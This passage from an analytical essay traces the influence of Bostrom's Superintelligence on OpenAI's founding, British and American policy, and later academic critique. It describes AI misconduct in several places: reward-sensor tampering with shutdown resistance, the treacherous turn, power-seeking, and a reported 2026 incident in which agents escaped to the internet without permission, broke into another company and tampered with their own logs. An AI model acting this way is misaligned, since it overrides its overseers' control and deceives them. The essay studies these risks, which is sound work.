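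Karnofsky also counted misuse as a risk alongside loss of control. A dictator or terrorist group with transformative AI might do permanent damage even if the AI followed its orders perfectly. Open Philanthropy had observed in 2015 that neither FHI nor MIRI had focused on these dangers. Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, had suggested that one country's military use of advanced AI might upset nuclear deterrence, and that this could be among the most serious and least studied risks.

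Karnofsky kept Bostrom's central worry under the name "accident risk". His example was a machine that learns by collecting rewards. It might discover that it could alter its own sensor to report the maximum reward forever, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off or changing it back. The example shows instrumental convergence but doesn't require a superintelligence or a takeoff. He gave job losses a lower priority because they would probably come gradually and leave time to respond.

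The broader term is vaguer than Bostrom's scenario, which is specific enough for critics to attack one step at a time. People may agree that AI will be transformative and mean very different things by it. The first definition is also hard to apply until the change has happened. In 2026 AI does a growing share of research at the leading companies, but no economic revolution has followed, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether transformative AI exists yet. The vagueness was partly an advantage for a grant-maker, which could pay for technical research, policy work and studies of misuse without first deciding which danger was the most likely.

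### The book and the founding of OpenAI

Some readers of *Superintelligence* decided to build AI themselves. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Like Bostrom, he reasoned that a machine with almost any goal could have a use for resources that people need. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly become very fast, but might also be so gradual that people barely noticed.

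On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. Google already owned DeepMind. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which is public largely because Musk later sued OpenAI over its shift from its original non-profit structure. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

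In June 2015 Altman proposed to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. He suggested that five people govern the project, including Musk, Gates and Moskovitz. In November he planned to require board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk preferred an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, but OpenAI began as a non-profit that December.

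None of these founding emails mentions Bostrom or his book. Altman's essay and Musk's endorsement show that both men took the book seriously shortly before they started OpenAI, but they don't show that it gave them the idea. The clearest link to the book is their fear of a single winner. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a trial exhibit indexed by Tech Emails, Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk that he and his colleagues shared the fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

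Bostrom had the same fear but drew a different lesson from it. In the model of an AI race that he published with Armstrong and Shulman, adding another team usually makes a disaster more likely. OpenAI's founders responded to the fear by starting another team. Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI day to day, told a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This could work in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the systems' capabilities would not stay similar for long enough.

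Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made that objection six days after OpenAI's launch. The article describes a hard takeoff in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. It argues that if that could happen, publishing every discovery would help whoever had the most computers and the fewest scruples. Someone sent the article to Musk in early January 2016, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing all the science was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. So within a month of the launch, the founders were considering a fast takeoff in their private discussion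 of how long to keep publishing.

Musk, who had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants for research on making AI safe, also became a major donor to OpenAI, a laboratory that hoped to build general AI before Google. In 2016 Karnofsky observed that Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, and said he knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the risks of AI. According to OpenAI, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk gave the non-profit just under $45 million, about half of what its other donors contributed.

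## What policymakers took up and what they left

FHI researchers also tried to influence governments by giving evidence to parliamentary committees, speaking to officials and writing reports for them. Officials were listening within about a year of the publication of *Superintelligence*, but governments put very little of the book's argument into recommendations, rules or budgets until 2023, a few months before the institute closed.

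### Oxford's claim of impact

The University of Oxford listed FHI's achievements in policy in the case study it submitted to the 2021 national assessment of research. Universities receive part of their public funding according to the results of this assessment, which rewards research that has changed something outside academia. Oxford wrote the case study to win credit and had every reason to choose its strongest examples. It made three claims about Parliament:

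- In 2016 a House of Commons committee called for a standing commission on AI, after FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt had given evidence.
- A House of Lords committee recommended more funding for PhD places in AI. It also wanted funding bodies to insist that applicants show awareness of how others might misuse their research. Bostrom had given evidence in October 2017.
- Also in October 2017, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members of both houses, recommended studying what other countries were doing. It quoted Allan Dafoe, the head of FHI's governance team, who had said that AI was both a national and an international issue.

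None of these recommendations is about a takeoff, a singleton or the control problem.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* partly supports the first claim. The MPs cited evidence from FHI and three other organisations in favour of a "Warnock-Style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. The MPs also cited a similar proposal from Nesta, an innovation charity, and the computer scientist Nick Jennings had praised Warnock's inquiry as a model before Cotton-Barratt spoke at the same hearing. Oxford's statement that Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" the recommendation is fair, but FHI was only one of several sources for the idea.

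The MPs wanted the commission to consider the social, ethical and legal effects of AI. The issues they had identified were mostly practical, such as bias, privacy, accountability and how to check that a system works as intended. They came closest to Bostrom's concerns when they asked for advice on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. They also mentioned that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch", a reference to the work on interruptible systems, but made no recommendation about it.

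Cotton-Barratt had not asked the MPs for much more, so if they left the control problem to researchers, they were following FHI's advice. According to the transcript in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), he told them that it was too early for definitive answers to many long-term questions and that they should not try to create them. He asked them to write rules that would still work if AI became radically more capable. When one MP asked how to align a machine's values with human morality, he replied that researchers were still drawing up agendas for studying the problem. The transcript dates the hearing to 24 May, while Oxford dates it to 24 March.

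The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was more explicit about its priorities. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), said the committee had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks and opportunities were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The committee had heard Bostrom in person and disagreed with him about what mattered.

The recommendation on misuse fits FHI's interest in dangerous knowledge, though many other people could have suggested it. It is odd for FHI to claim the recommendation on PhD places as an achievement, because Bostrom had argued that people should learn to control a superintelligence before anyone built one. Training more AI researchers would bring superintelligence closer unless enough of them worked on safety.

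### The United Nations and the White House

Sandberg records that Bostrom appeared at the United Nations on 7 October 2015. This shows that diplomats were willing to hear from him a year after the book came out, but not that they adopted his ideas.

The White House left a much fuller record. In 2016 its science office held public workshops on AI and asked for written comments, and 161 people and organisations replied. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of several replies, including one that Bostrom sent for FHI. He proposed four topics that researchers could start on immediately:

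- scalable oversight, or making sure that a system behaves as intended when people can rarely give it feedback;
- interruptibility, the subject of Armstrong's work with DeepMind on off switches;
- reward hacking, where a system takes its objective too literally and finds a destructive way to achieve it;
- value learning, or working out what people want without asking them directly, even when they are not fully rational.

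All four are parts of the control problem, but a government could fund them without believing that superintelligence was near. In its submission to the White House, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligent AI as Bostrom's book presented it. It also called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering. Bostrom and his critics thus both told the White House that safety research deserved money.

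The official response came that October, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council described an intelligence explosion that might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It expected general AI to take at least decades, and thought explosive growth far from certain and perhaps impossible. It argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

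This last argument is good if there is plenty of time. If the same policy is best either way, a government does not need to know how likely the danger is. But suppose that making superintelligence safe takes ten years of intensive work. A government can then wait twenty years to start if superintelligence is thirty years away, but only two if it is twelve years away. The argument therefore depended on the council's forecast, and the officials who introduced the report thought it very unlikely that machines would match broad human intelligence within twenty years. Ten years later, the AI Futures Project thinks AI could well pass that level before 2028.

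President Obama answered questions about AI risk and Bostrom's book in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he saw some sense in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI was coming, so that a later generation could respond. This approach would work only if AI improved without a sudden jump.

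Bostrom's argument seems to have reached the White House partly through the book's famous readers. Obama mentioned Elon Musk, and the council attributed recent fears to "influential industry leaders". MIRI called the council's report "very promising" because it acknowledged the risk and recommended long-term research, but the council politely declined to endorse the book's claim that preparing for superintelligence was urgent.

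### Terms that officials could use

FHI's governance researchers had more success with ideas that did not require officials to believe in superintelligence. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda turned a philosophical problem into questions for political scientists and economists: how AI capabilities might develop, how countries and companies would compete over them, and which institutions could govern them well. A researcher could study competition between America and China, for example, without having an opinion on whether a machine would seek power.

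*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, focused on human criminals and hostile states using AI, rather than on an AI with its own goals. Its 26 authors came from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and other organisations. They considered attacks on computers, physical attacks and threats to politics. One danger was the automation of "spear phishing", the sending of emails written to deceive one particular person. If a fraudster writes 20 such emails a day and one in 200 succeeds, he finds a victim every ten days. Software that wrote 20,000 a day at the same success rate would find 100 victims a day.

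The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited this example two months later, in the same report that set superintelligence aside. Police forces and security agencies already deal with fraudsters and hackers, so officials could see what to do about AI that helped these criminals. No comparable agency dealt with the control problem, and a government that handles misuse successfully can still be unprepared for an AI that does harm without being told to.

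The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and colleagues published in 2020, came more directly from *Superintelligence*. It was a proposal for companies rather than legislators. A company would promise in advance to share its profits if advanced AI made them extraordinarily large. It might, for example, agree to give away half of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. If world output were $100 trillion and the company made $1.4 trillion, it would give away $200 billion. A company might agree to this while such profits seem remote, because the promise would then cost it almost nothing. The University of Oxford says the proposal extends an economic idea in Bostrom's book, that the owners of machines could end up with nearly all the world's income.

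FHI researchers made similar adjustments when they wrote about existential risk in general. *Existential Risk* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a problem for diplomats and urged governments to build international capacity to deal with it. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's evidence to a Lords inquiry, recommended a structure that companies already use to manage risk. Typically, one group of staff manages the risks, another oversees that work, and independent auditors check both.

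Meanwhile, FHI kept writing about superintelligence for academic readers. In 2020 Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn published the chapter *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. The institute still shared Bostrom's concerns, but officials could now use its work without sharing them.

### The return of the control problem

AI risk became much harder for governments to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess public risks, describes how the issue then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European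 Union endorsed the summit's declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm and of problems in keeping AI under control.

In 2018, the Lords committee that heard from Bostrom called for a global summit on AI. But it wanted norms for AI in general, and the sudden success of chatbots explains the timing of the Bletchley summit much better. The warnings of 2023 clearly resemble Bostrom's book, but this does not show that FHI caused the summit.

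"Loss of control" has since become a standard heading in official documents. Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to assess four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The drafters define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes they list include deception, self-improvement and power-seeking, all of which Bostrom had discussed. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also covers loss of control and notes that experts disagree about how likely it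 is.

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Russell had also written about these ideas, so the best evidence of a connection to FHI is the people involved. In 2020 FHI researchers helped to write *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report led by OpenAI that recommended outside audits and better reporting of AI incidents. The University of Oxford highlights Jade Leung, Markus Anderljung and Carina Prunkl among its authors. Leung later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, Anderljung a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code, and Prunkl a lead writer of the 2026 safety report. People from FHI's circle therefore helped to run these projects, but that does not establish who proposed any particular passage, and Bengio and many others with no background at FHI had come to the same concerns.

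Officials also took up the control problem without most of the scenario that accompanied it. A regulator can work on loss of control without expecting a fast takeoff or a singleton, because a model could escape a company's control and do great damage without pulling far ahead of other AI systems or taking over the world.

#### Superintelligence in Parliament

British ministers now treat superintelligence as a possibility that policy must cover. In December 2025 the government told the House of Lords that the development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax warned the House that there might be only about five years to protect humanity from superintelligence, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates.

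Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked the government to seek an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. In that debate, also recorded in Hansard, Lord Strasburger described a system that improves itself too fast for people to intervene, and one that learns to gather resources and protect itself from shutdown because this helps it achieve its goals. These are Bostrom's fast takeoff and instrumental convergence, almost unchanged. Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support and quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. By then, peers could get these arguments from campaigners and company heads without reading Bostrom. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a critic of the arguments, traces two prominent warnings of 2025 to the reasoning in Good's 1965 paper and *Superintelligence*.

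Hunt also returned to Warnock, whose committee had proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. He wanted politicians to think about superintelligence equally early. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, perhaps with help from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In 2016 the Commons committee had recommended a commission on AI at the same institute. FHI had suggested a very similar commission, modelled on Warnock's, ten years before Tarassenko spoke.

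The government has gone further with testing. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords on 3 February that the AI Security Institute had carried out more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months, against red lines that included deception and self-replication. But as Tarassenko had pointed out, the institute depended on voluntary agreements with companies. Britain had made part of Bostrom's concern a research programme but had not put it into law.

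#### Bills in the United States

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. *Reason* magazine reported in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Bostrom's broad definition of superintelligence suits a philosophical argument but is of little use to an inspector who has to stop a project before it succeeds. A ban therefore needs earlier signs. Those signs may also fit ordinary products, and *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

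The bill shares Bostrom's fear but not his aim, which was for people to build superintelligence once they could control it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is closer to Bostrom's analysis. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, the act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Ten years before the draft, the council that advised Obama had doubted that explosive growth was possible.

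Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. In that time, AI capability would grow nearly threefold if it doubled every year, but 64-fold if it doubled every three months. The law's limits might therefore take effect too late to stop the kind of growth they are meant to prevent.

Neither *Reason* nor Transformer traces these proposals to FHI, so the only connection is that the ideas are similar. Policymakers have taken up the singleton much less than the other parts of the framing. Hunt's examples of international agreement were a nuclear arms treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which independent states negotiated and can leave. Both fall far short of the global authority that Bostrom considered in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

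### Whether the agenda distracted from present harms

An old objection became more prominent in 2023 because governments were paying attention to the risk of extinction. Critics argued that speculation about future machines distracted from people AI was already harming, for example through biased decisions, false information or lost jobs. The journal *Nature* published an editorial that June telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today.

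Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and Émile Torres made a broader version of the argument in 2024. They traced the ambition to build general AI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and those movements to eugenics. In their view, companies that pursue general AI harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because people can test such systems properly.

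An idea's history does not show whether it is true. A machine could resist its operators whatever the motives of the people who first worried about it. But the complaint about accountability does not depend on that history. If companies can gain a reputation for responsibility by discussing extinction, they may face less pressure over the products they sell now.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that under longtermism no present injustice can outweigh even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, because that chance is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people. This is a strong objection to *Astronomical Waste* but a weaker one to concern about extinction in general, because a 5 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today means an expected 400 million deaths, without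 counting future people. Loi and colleagues object more forcefully that such percentages are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that multiplying them gives a false impression of precision.

They add that longtermists focus on dangers that do not threaten companies' profits. The American bills of 2026 are evidence against this, because a ban on superintelligence or a limit on the growth of capabilities would directly threaten those profits.

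#### The survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

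One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

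The headlines about existential threats raised concern about them. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had none, and the researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

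| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
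| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the changes should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It was large enough to deserve some attention, but it did not recur in the bigger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without an adjustment for multiple tests, about three would pass that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

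This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage, since participants answered soon after reading. It also doesn't settle the main political question, which is whether officials and funders neglect those problems when they turn to loss of control. They face a constraint that readers don't, because a ministry that assigns ten people to loss of control cannot assign the same ten to discrimination.

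#### Officials and money

The evidence on whether the agenda distracted governments is mixed. The committees that heard from FHI in 2016 and 2017 concentrated on ordinary harms, so the institute's access did not distract them much. After Bletchley, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that British policy had become far too focused on a narrow view of safety, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’*. This supports the view that the agenda had crowded out other concerns. But the committee wanted ministers to pay more attention to economic opportunities and competition, which were not the main concerns of Gebru and Torres.

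Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Open Philanthropy also funded a fellowship that placed Max Katz in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder's network had access to an important office, but to show distraction, critics would also need evidence that the senators dropped or weakened measures on present harms as a result. For governments more widely, critics could compare the staff and money that regulators devoted to discrimination, privacy and job losses before and after 2023.

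## How far researchers accepted the framing, 2014 to 2026

Whether governments were right to take up the control problem depends partly on whether Bostrom's argument for it is sound, and researchers disagreed about that as soon as *Superintelligence* came out. Many later accepted that people could lose control of advanced AI, but fewer accepted every step of Bostrom's argument. Two of the critics knew his work first-hand, one as an FHI employee and the other as his collaborator on a survey.

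### Early reviews and a disputed poll

Brundage reviewed *Superintelligence* in the journal *Futures* in 2015. He was impatient with newspaper articles that claimed to debunk the book by listing things AI could not yet do. Bostrom had acknowledged that superintelligence might be decades away, so its absence in 2015 did not refute the book.

He took researchers' doubts about an intelligence explosion more seriously. Besides Hanson, he cited Katja Grace, who had looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them and found surprisingly little. If extra effort speeds progress only slightly, a machine that multiplies the effort may not cause an explosion. He also quoted Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI research might run into a "wall" of growing complexity. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent, and Bengio thought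 computers might likewise be about as clever as people but have quicker access to knowledge.

Brundage found little practical advice in the last chapters. Bostrom's proposal that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones is hard to disagree with, but he said little about which technologies he meant or how anyone could change their pace. But Brundage thought the book would be useful even if superintelligence never came, because it shows how sensible-looking instructions to a much weaker machine can go wrong.

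The first attempt to test the book against expert opinion came in March 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence send a single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for major contributions, usually over at least ten years. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 fellows who replied, or 41 per cent:

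- within 10 years: nobody;
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent (6 people);
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent (54 people);
- never: 25 per cent (20 people).

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with a subtitle stating that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), they pointed out that the poll had not asked about danger. Russell had taken part and had chosen "more than 25 years". They argued that nobody would ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change just because most of them were more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75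 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, since the poll had no option for fellows who thought it merely possible.

Dafoe and Russell are right about what the poll could show. It is decent evidence that eminent AI researchers thought superintelligence was a long way off, and that a quarter of those who replied expected that nobody would ever build it. If that quarter were right, Bostrom's argument would fail at its first step. But the figure Dafoe and Russell set against the poll, from Müller and Bostrom's survey, is weak. More than half of the most cited authors who replied to that survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people.

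Etzioni responded that he still disagreed on many details but agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an unnamed fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### The argument without a sudden jump

Neither side in that exchange examined the steps of the argument. Tom Adamczewski did so while working at FHI. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), he argued that Bostrom's conclusion rests on a discontinuity in the capabilities of one AI system. Three other parts of the book depend on it:

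- Decisive strategic advantage. To dominate the world, a system has to be far more capable than every other AI. If progress is gradual, its rivals will be close behind.
- The lack of room for trial and error. If progress is gradual, people can find mistakes in weaker systems and correct them before the stakes become extreme.
- The treacherous turn. If progress is gradual, some systems will presumably try to deceive people before they are good at it, and people will catch them.

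By 2019 several writers had stopped relying on a jump. The table sets out the arguments that Adamczewski compared.

| Argument | Needs a jump | Blames misaligned AI | Scale of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Existential |
| Christiano and Grace: human values gradually lose their influence | No | Yes | Left open |
| People misuse AI | No | No | Rarely existential |
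| AI makes war between great powers more likely | No | No | Rarely existential |
| Competition erodes what people value | No | No | Rarely existential |

He complained that nobody had worked out the newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated the people working on AI risk. A critic who refutes the jump may therefore believe he has refuted the whole case, when the researchers he is criticising may have given up the jump years earlier.

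*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the change was smaller than it looked. It says Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown that AI able to match people at everything would improve very quickly, and that Christiano disagreed with them only about the years before that point. Bostrom expected growth to speed up abruptly when a machine reaches the human level and again at the crossover. In the gradual view, weaker systems already help a little with research, so progress speeds up earlier and superintelligence arrives sooner. The post compares guns, which took centuries of small improvements to surpass the crossbow, with nuclear weapons, which do not work until every part is in place. It argues that most technologies develop like guns, so anyone who expects AI to develop like nuclear weapons needs a specific reason.

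The reply is convincing about decisive advantage. With weekly doubling, a six-month lead is overwhelming even though the growth curve is smooth. The treacherous turn doesn't strictly need a jump either. The AI in Bostrom's story about the happy sponsor improves step by step, and its behavior changes when it becomes clever enough to think of the electrodes. Adamczewski's claim is therefore too strong if "discontinuity" means a break in the trend, but it holds up well if the word means growth too fast for people to react to.

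The evidence better supports what he said about warnings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, but people found out. If progress is gradual, one would expect roughly this kind of incident, in which systems misbehave and conceal it badly.

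People can notice a fault in an AI system and still not fix it. One person who commented on Adamczewski's analysis suggested that a misaligned system may be "aligned enough" to be worth selling, so its owner keeps using it. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. A third pointed out that many people who cited the jump had never thought it probable, only likely enough to prepare for, so their case holds even if a gradual takeoff is more likely.

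### What philosophers treat as central

By 2024 philosophers had reworked the argument so that it needed fewer of Bostrom's steps. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a review of the debate in *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) identified two arguments as especially influential. The first, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, is that some advanced AI systems might seek power and get it, that this could be catastrophic for people, and that companies might build such systems anyway. The second, the Singularity Hypothesis, is that AI able to contribute to AI research will set off a period of rapid improvement.

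Bales and colleagues use the argument about rapid improvement to support the one about machines taking power, since rapid improvement is one way machines could become capable enough to do it. But AI could also gain power without any single system pulling ahead of all the others. Software is easy to copy, so many moderately capable systems might cooperate, and people might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones. Bales and colleagues ask only whether a system is very good at tasks that help it gain power, such as persuasion or weapons research, without treating intelligence as a single general quantity or assuming that the system is conscious.

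Orthogonality and instrumental convergence remain part of the framing because both are needed to explain why a machine would seek power that its makers never meant it to have. Most philosophical criticism has targeted these two theses.

#### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller, who ran the expert survey with Bostrom, became one of the critics. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), he and Michael Cannon argued that the case for danger relies on two different senses of "intelligence". They accept the orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent machine could have any goal, if intelligence means what Bostrom meant by it, skill at finding means to a given end. But they think a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a machine would try to make its goals rational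 and ethically coherent, and might not go on making paperclips. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis does not apply to the machines that could threaten humanity.

Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history with general intelligence in the rich sense have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their aims and giving them up. There is therefore little reason to count on reflection to reform a machine.

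A dangerous machine may also not need to reflect on its final goal at all. A chess program beats every human player without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile. Seizing power in a country would take a much wider range of skills, including replacing a failing plan, but a machine could revise all its plans without reconsidering its final goal. Müller and Cannon would have to show that these wider skills come with moral reflection. The two may go together in people, who learn to plan and to judge one another at the same time. This is the most promising way to defend Müller and Cannon's view, but nobody has shown that the link holds for machines.

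#### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

The objections to instrumental convergence are more varied, because the thesis covers several means and some may be more widely useful than others. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow examined these means one at a time and concluded that some plausibly serve most goals and others do not.

A machine has much more reason to resist being switched off if it controls what happens next, as a toy case shows. Suppose a machine has random desires about ten possible futures, in one of which people have switched it off. If staying on lets it choose freely among the other nine, there is a nine in ten chance that it will want to stay on, because that is the chance that its favourite future is one of those nine. If staying on instead leaves the outcome to chance, the machine has to compare being off with the average of the other nine. It is then as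 likely to prefer being off as staying on, provided strong likes are as common as strong dislikes. This result supports Bostrom's argument, which concerns machines with a great deal of control, more than it supports warnings about weak machines.

Bales and colleagues reply that Gallow's negative results assume desires drawn at random from all possible ones, and that no company builds AI that way. If engineers train a system to finish long projects, it will have goals that it cannot achieve while switched off. They acknowledge that this reply also raises a problem for Bostrom, who supported his thesis by appealing to a wide range of goals. If only the likely goals matter, he and his followers need to say which those are. Goertzel made this complaint in 2015, and philosophers now largely accept it.

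The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes only one item on Bostrom's list. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, he argues that an AI might be unable to control the goals of an improved successor, and would then have good reason not to build one. People face the same control problem with AI. His argument could rule out a machine that secretly rewrites itself. But companies can order AI to improve AI, and in 2026 that is how AI comes to do this work. An AI that had reason not to build a successor might then try to influence the successor's goals instead of refusing the work. Chan and colleagues list this among the dangers of automated research, warning that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones.

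Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, are sympathetic to the doubt that pressure to seek power would lead an AI to kill everyone. A state may seek power without wiping out every rival, because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI with even a modest concern for human welfare might likewise stop well short of wiping out humanity. A natural reply is that engineers would still have to give the AI that concern, though this would be easier than giving it a perfect set of values. Survivors might also permanently lose control of their future, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe too.

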